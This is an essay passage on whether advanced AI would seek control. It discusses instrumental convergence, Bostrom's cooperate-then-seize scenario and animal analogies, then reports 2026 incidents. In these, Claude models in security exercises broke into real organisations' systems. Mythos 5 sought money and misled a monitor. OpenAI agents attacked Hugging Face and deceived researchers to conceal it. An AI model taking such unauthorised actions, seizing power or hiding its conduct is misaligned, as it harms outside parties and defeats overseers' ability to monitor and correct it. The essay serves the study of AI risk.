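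If an agent can get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, it has no better option, whatever it wants. This conclusion doesn't depend on counting reward functions, so it avoids the Dreamland problem. An agent that wanted to count sheep in Dreamland could use absolute power to go there. No agent will have literally absolute power, but Tarsney shows that coming close to it would be nearly as attractive.

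An agent might still decide not to seek control. Suppose it values the best outcome at 1, the worst at 0, and the outcome it expects if it leaves things as they are at u. If a successful attempt at total power brings the best outcome and a failed one brings the worst, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is greater than u. An agent satisfied with its situation, at u = 0.9, needs a chance of more than 90 percent, while an agent at u = 0.2 needs a chance of more than 20 percent.

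People could discourage a machine from trying to take control by making the attempt more likely to fail or by giving the machine a better alternative. But the chance of success rises as a machine becomes more capable. A machine could therefore cooperate for years and then try to take control without any change in its goals. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that wants to calculate the digits of pi and cooperates with people until it expects that destroying them would let it calculate more digits.

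Instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting what a machine would do if it were far more capable than everyone else, as in the gorilla comparison. Tarsney expects it to predict much less in a world like today's, where seeking power is risky and even the most powerful people cannot hope for absolute power. Instrumental convergence also assumes that the machine has no strong aversion to seizing power, but training could create one. Tarsney does not claim that training will fail, so he leaves Thorstad's main question open.

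### Sparrows, bees and horses

Bostrom began his book *Superintelligence* with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl to help them build nests and watch for the neighbourhood cat. One sparrow suggests first working out how to tame an owl, but the others think finding an egg will be hard enough and fly off to look for one. Bostrom leaves the ending unknown, but readers can guess it. Owls eat small birds, so his choice of species gives the stronger party a motive to harm the weaker one and makes the story less neutral than it looks.

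With other animals, the story might end differently. Species with conflicting aims often settle into one of three peaceful arrangements:

- In mutualism, each side gets something from the other. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking the young, apparently because the wolves catch more rodents there. People could do great harm to honeybees but protect them because bees pollinate crops.
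- In avoidance, fighting costs more than keeping away. Swimmers move to another beach when there are jellyfish, and nobody tries to exterminate the jellyfish.
- In indifference, the stronger side barely notices the weaker one, as most people barely notice plankton.

Some people argue that even a misaligned AI would probably cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. Greater ability makes it easier to destroy a rival, but it also makes trade and avoidance easier. An AI that needed electricity could seize the power grid or invent a better solar panel. People and AI systems can also talk to each other, whereas people cannot hire ants to inspect narrow pipes because they cannot explain the job to them.

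The stronger side does not always attack, but it has less reason to hold back as its advantage grows. In the hawk–dove game, the risk of injury restrains evenly matched animals, but a much stronger side faces less of that risk. The stronger side can also more easily replace whatever the weaker one provides.

The decline of horses in the United States shows how mutualism can end without hostility. The country had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, and people fed and bred them because farms and cities needed their labour. Tractors and trucks then did the work more cheaply, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left.

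Other AI systems might restrain a powerful one. Bostrom says that an agent with equally powerful competitors may have little to gain from grabbing resources, and that nobody fully understands how such rivalries would work. But AI systems could reach a settlement that excludes people, just as European governments invited no Africans when they met in Berlin in 1884 to agree on rules for claiming African territory.

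Indifference is the most relevant case for the gorilla comparison because it accounts for most of the harm people have done to gorillas. Loggers and farmers cleared gorillas' forests because they wanted timber and fields. Hunters do kill gorillas for meat, but snares set for antelope also maim them. Indifference protects plankton only because people rarely want anything that plankton need. A machine indifferent to people could likewise be harmless if it spent its time composing music, but disastrous if it wanted the land under their cities.

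The number of mountain gorillas has risen from about 250 in the early 1980s to more than 1,000, largely because governments, conservationists and tourists decided that the gorillas were worth protecting. Their recovery shows that a much stronger species can treat a weaker one well. But the gorillas had no say in this protection and could not enforce it if people changed their minds. People living under a well-disposed machine could be in the same position, as they would under the motherly machines that Hinton has proposed.

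### What models did in the 2026 security tests

Four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 provide some evidence about the motives of current systems. In each one, a Claude model was doing a cybersecurity exercise that required it to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left it connected. The models ended up breaking into real organisations' systems.

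Anthropic found that the models were reckless and tended to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. It also found that their reasoning was biased, as they interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no attempt to hide what they had done, no coordination with other AI agents and no goal beyond the assigned task.

The models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode with added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that the systems were real, though it usually carried on when Anthropic repeated the situation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

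Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When researchers strengthened that evidence, it more often acknowledged that it might cause real harm, but it continued until the evidence was unmistakable. It had also looked for money to buy something it needed for the task. This is a small example of what Omohundro predicted, since the model sought resources even though no one had given it a desire for wealth.

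The incidents support the reply to Zador and LeCun, because models did real harm, apparently through carelessness rather than a drive to dominate. But the incidents are poor evidence that models seek control. The exercises told the models to break into something, so they did not have to work out for themselves that a break-in would be useful. The findings also do not show how the models would have responded to an attempt to shut them down.

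The absence of concealment is only partly reassuring, because a model that treats its actions as part of an exercise has little reason to hide them. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. When Anthropic later tested one of its automated monitors on the Mythos 5 record, the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the episode was a simulation, so overseers can be misled even by a model that is not trying to deceive them.

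Motives are also hard to infer from what models write. In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks to the models' belief that they were in a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' actual beliefs based on their stated ones.

Such incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no others as serious. But when it recreated the most worrying incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic was assessing its own products, and it has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

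Other incidents besides these four cases occurred the same summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported from its own tests. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

A separate case at OpenAI did involve concealment. Hundreds of its agents took part in a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Ma, Hinton said that the agents had been told to find a way to exploit a software flaw, and that they worked together and deceived researchers to hide what they had done. Hiding is a useful intermediate aim for almost any task that people might interrupt, so this case supports instrumental convergence better than Anthropic's four do. But it falls far short of catastrophic goal pursuit,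 since nothing in Ma's account suggests that the agents were pursuing lasting power over anyone.
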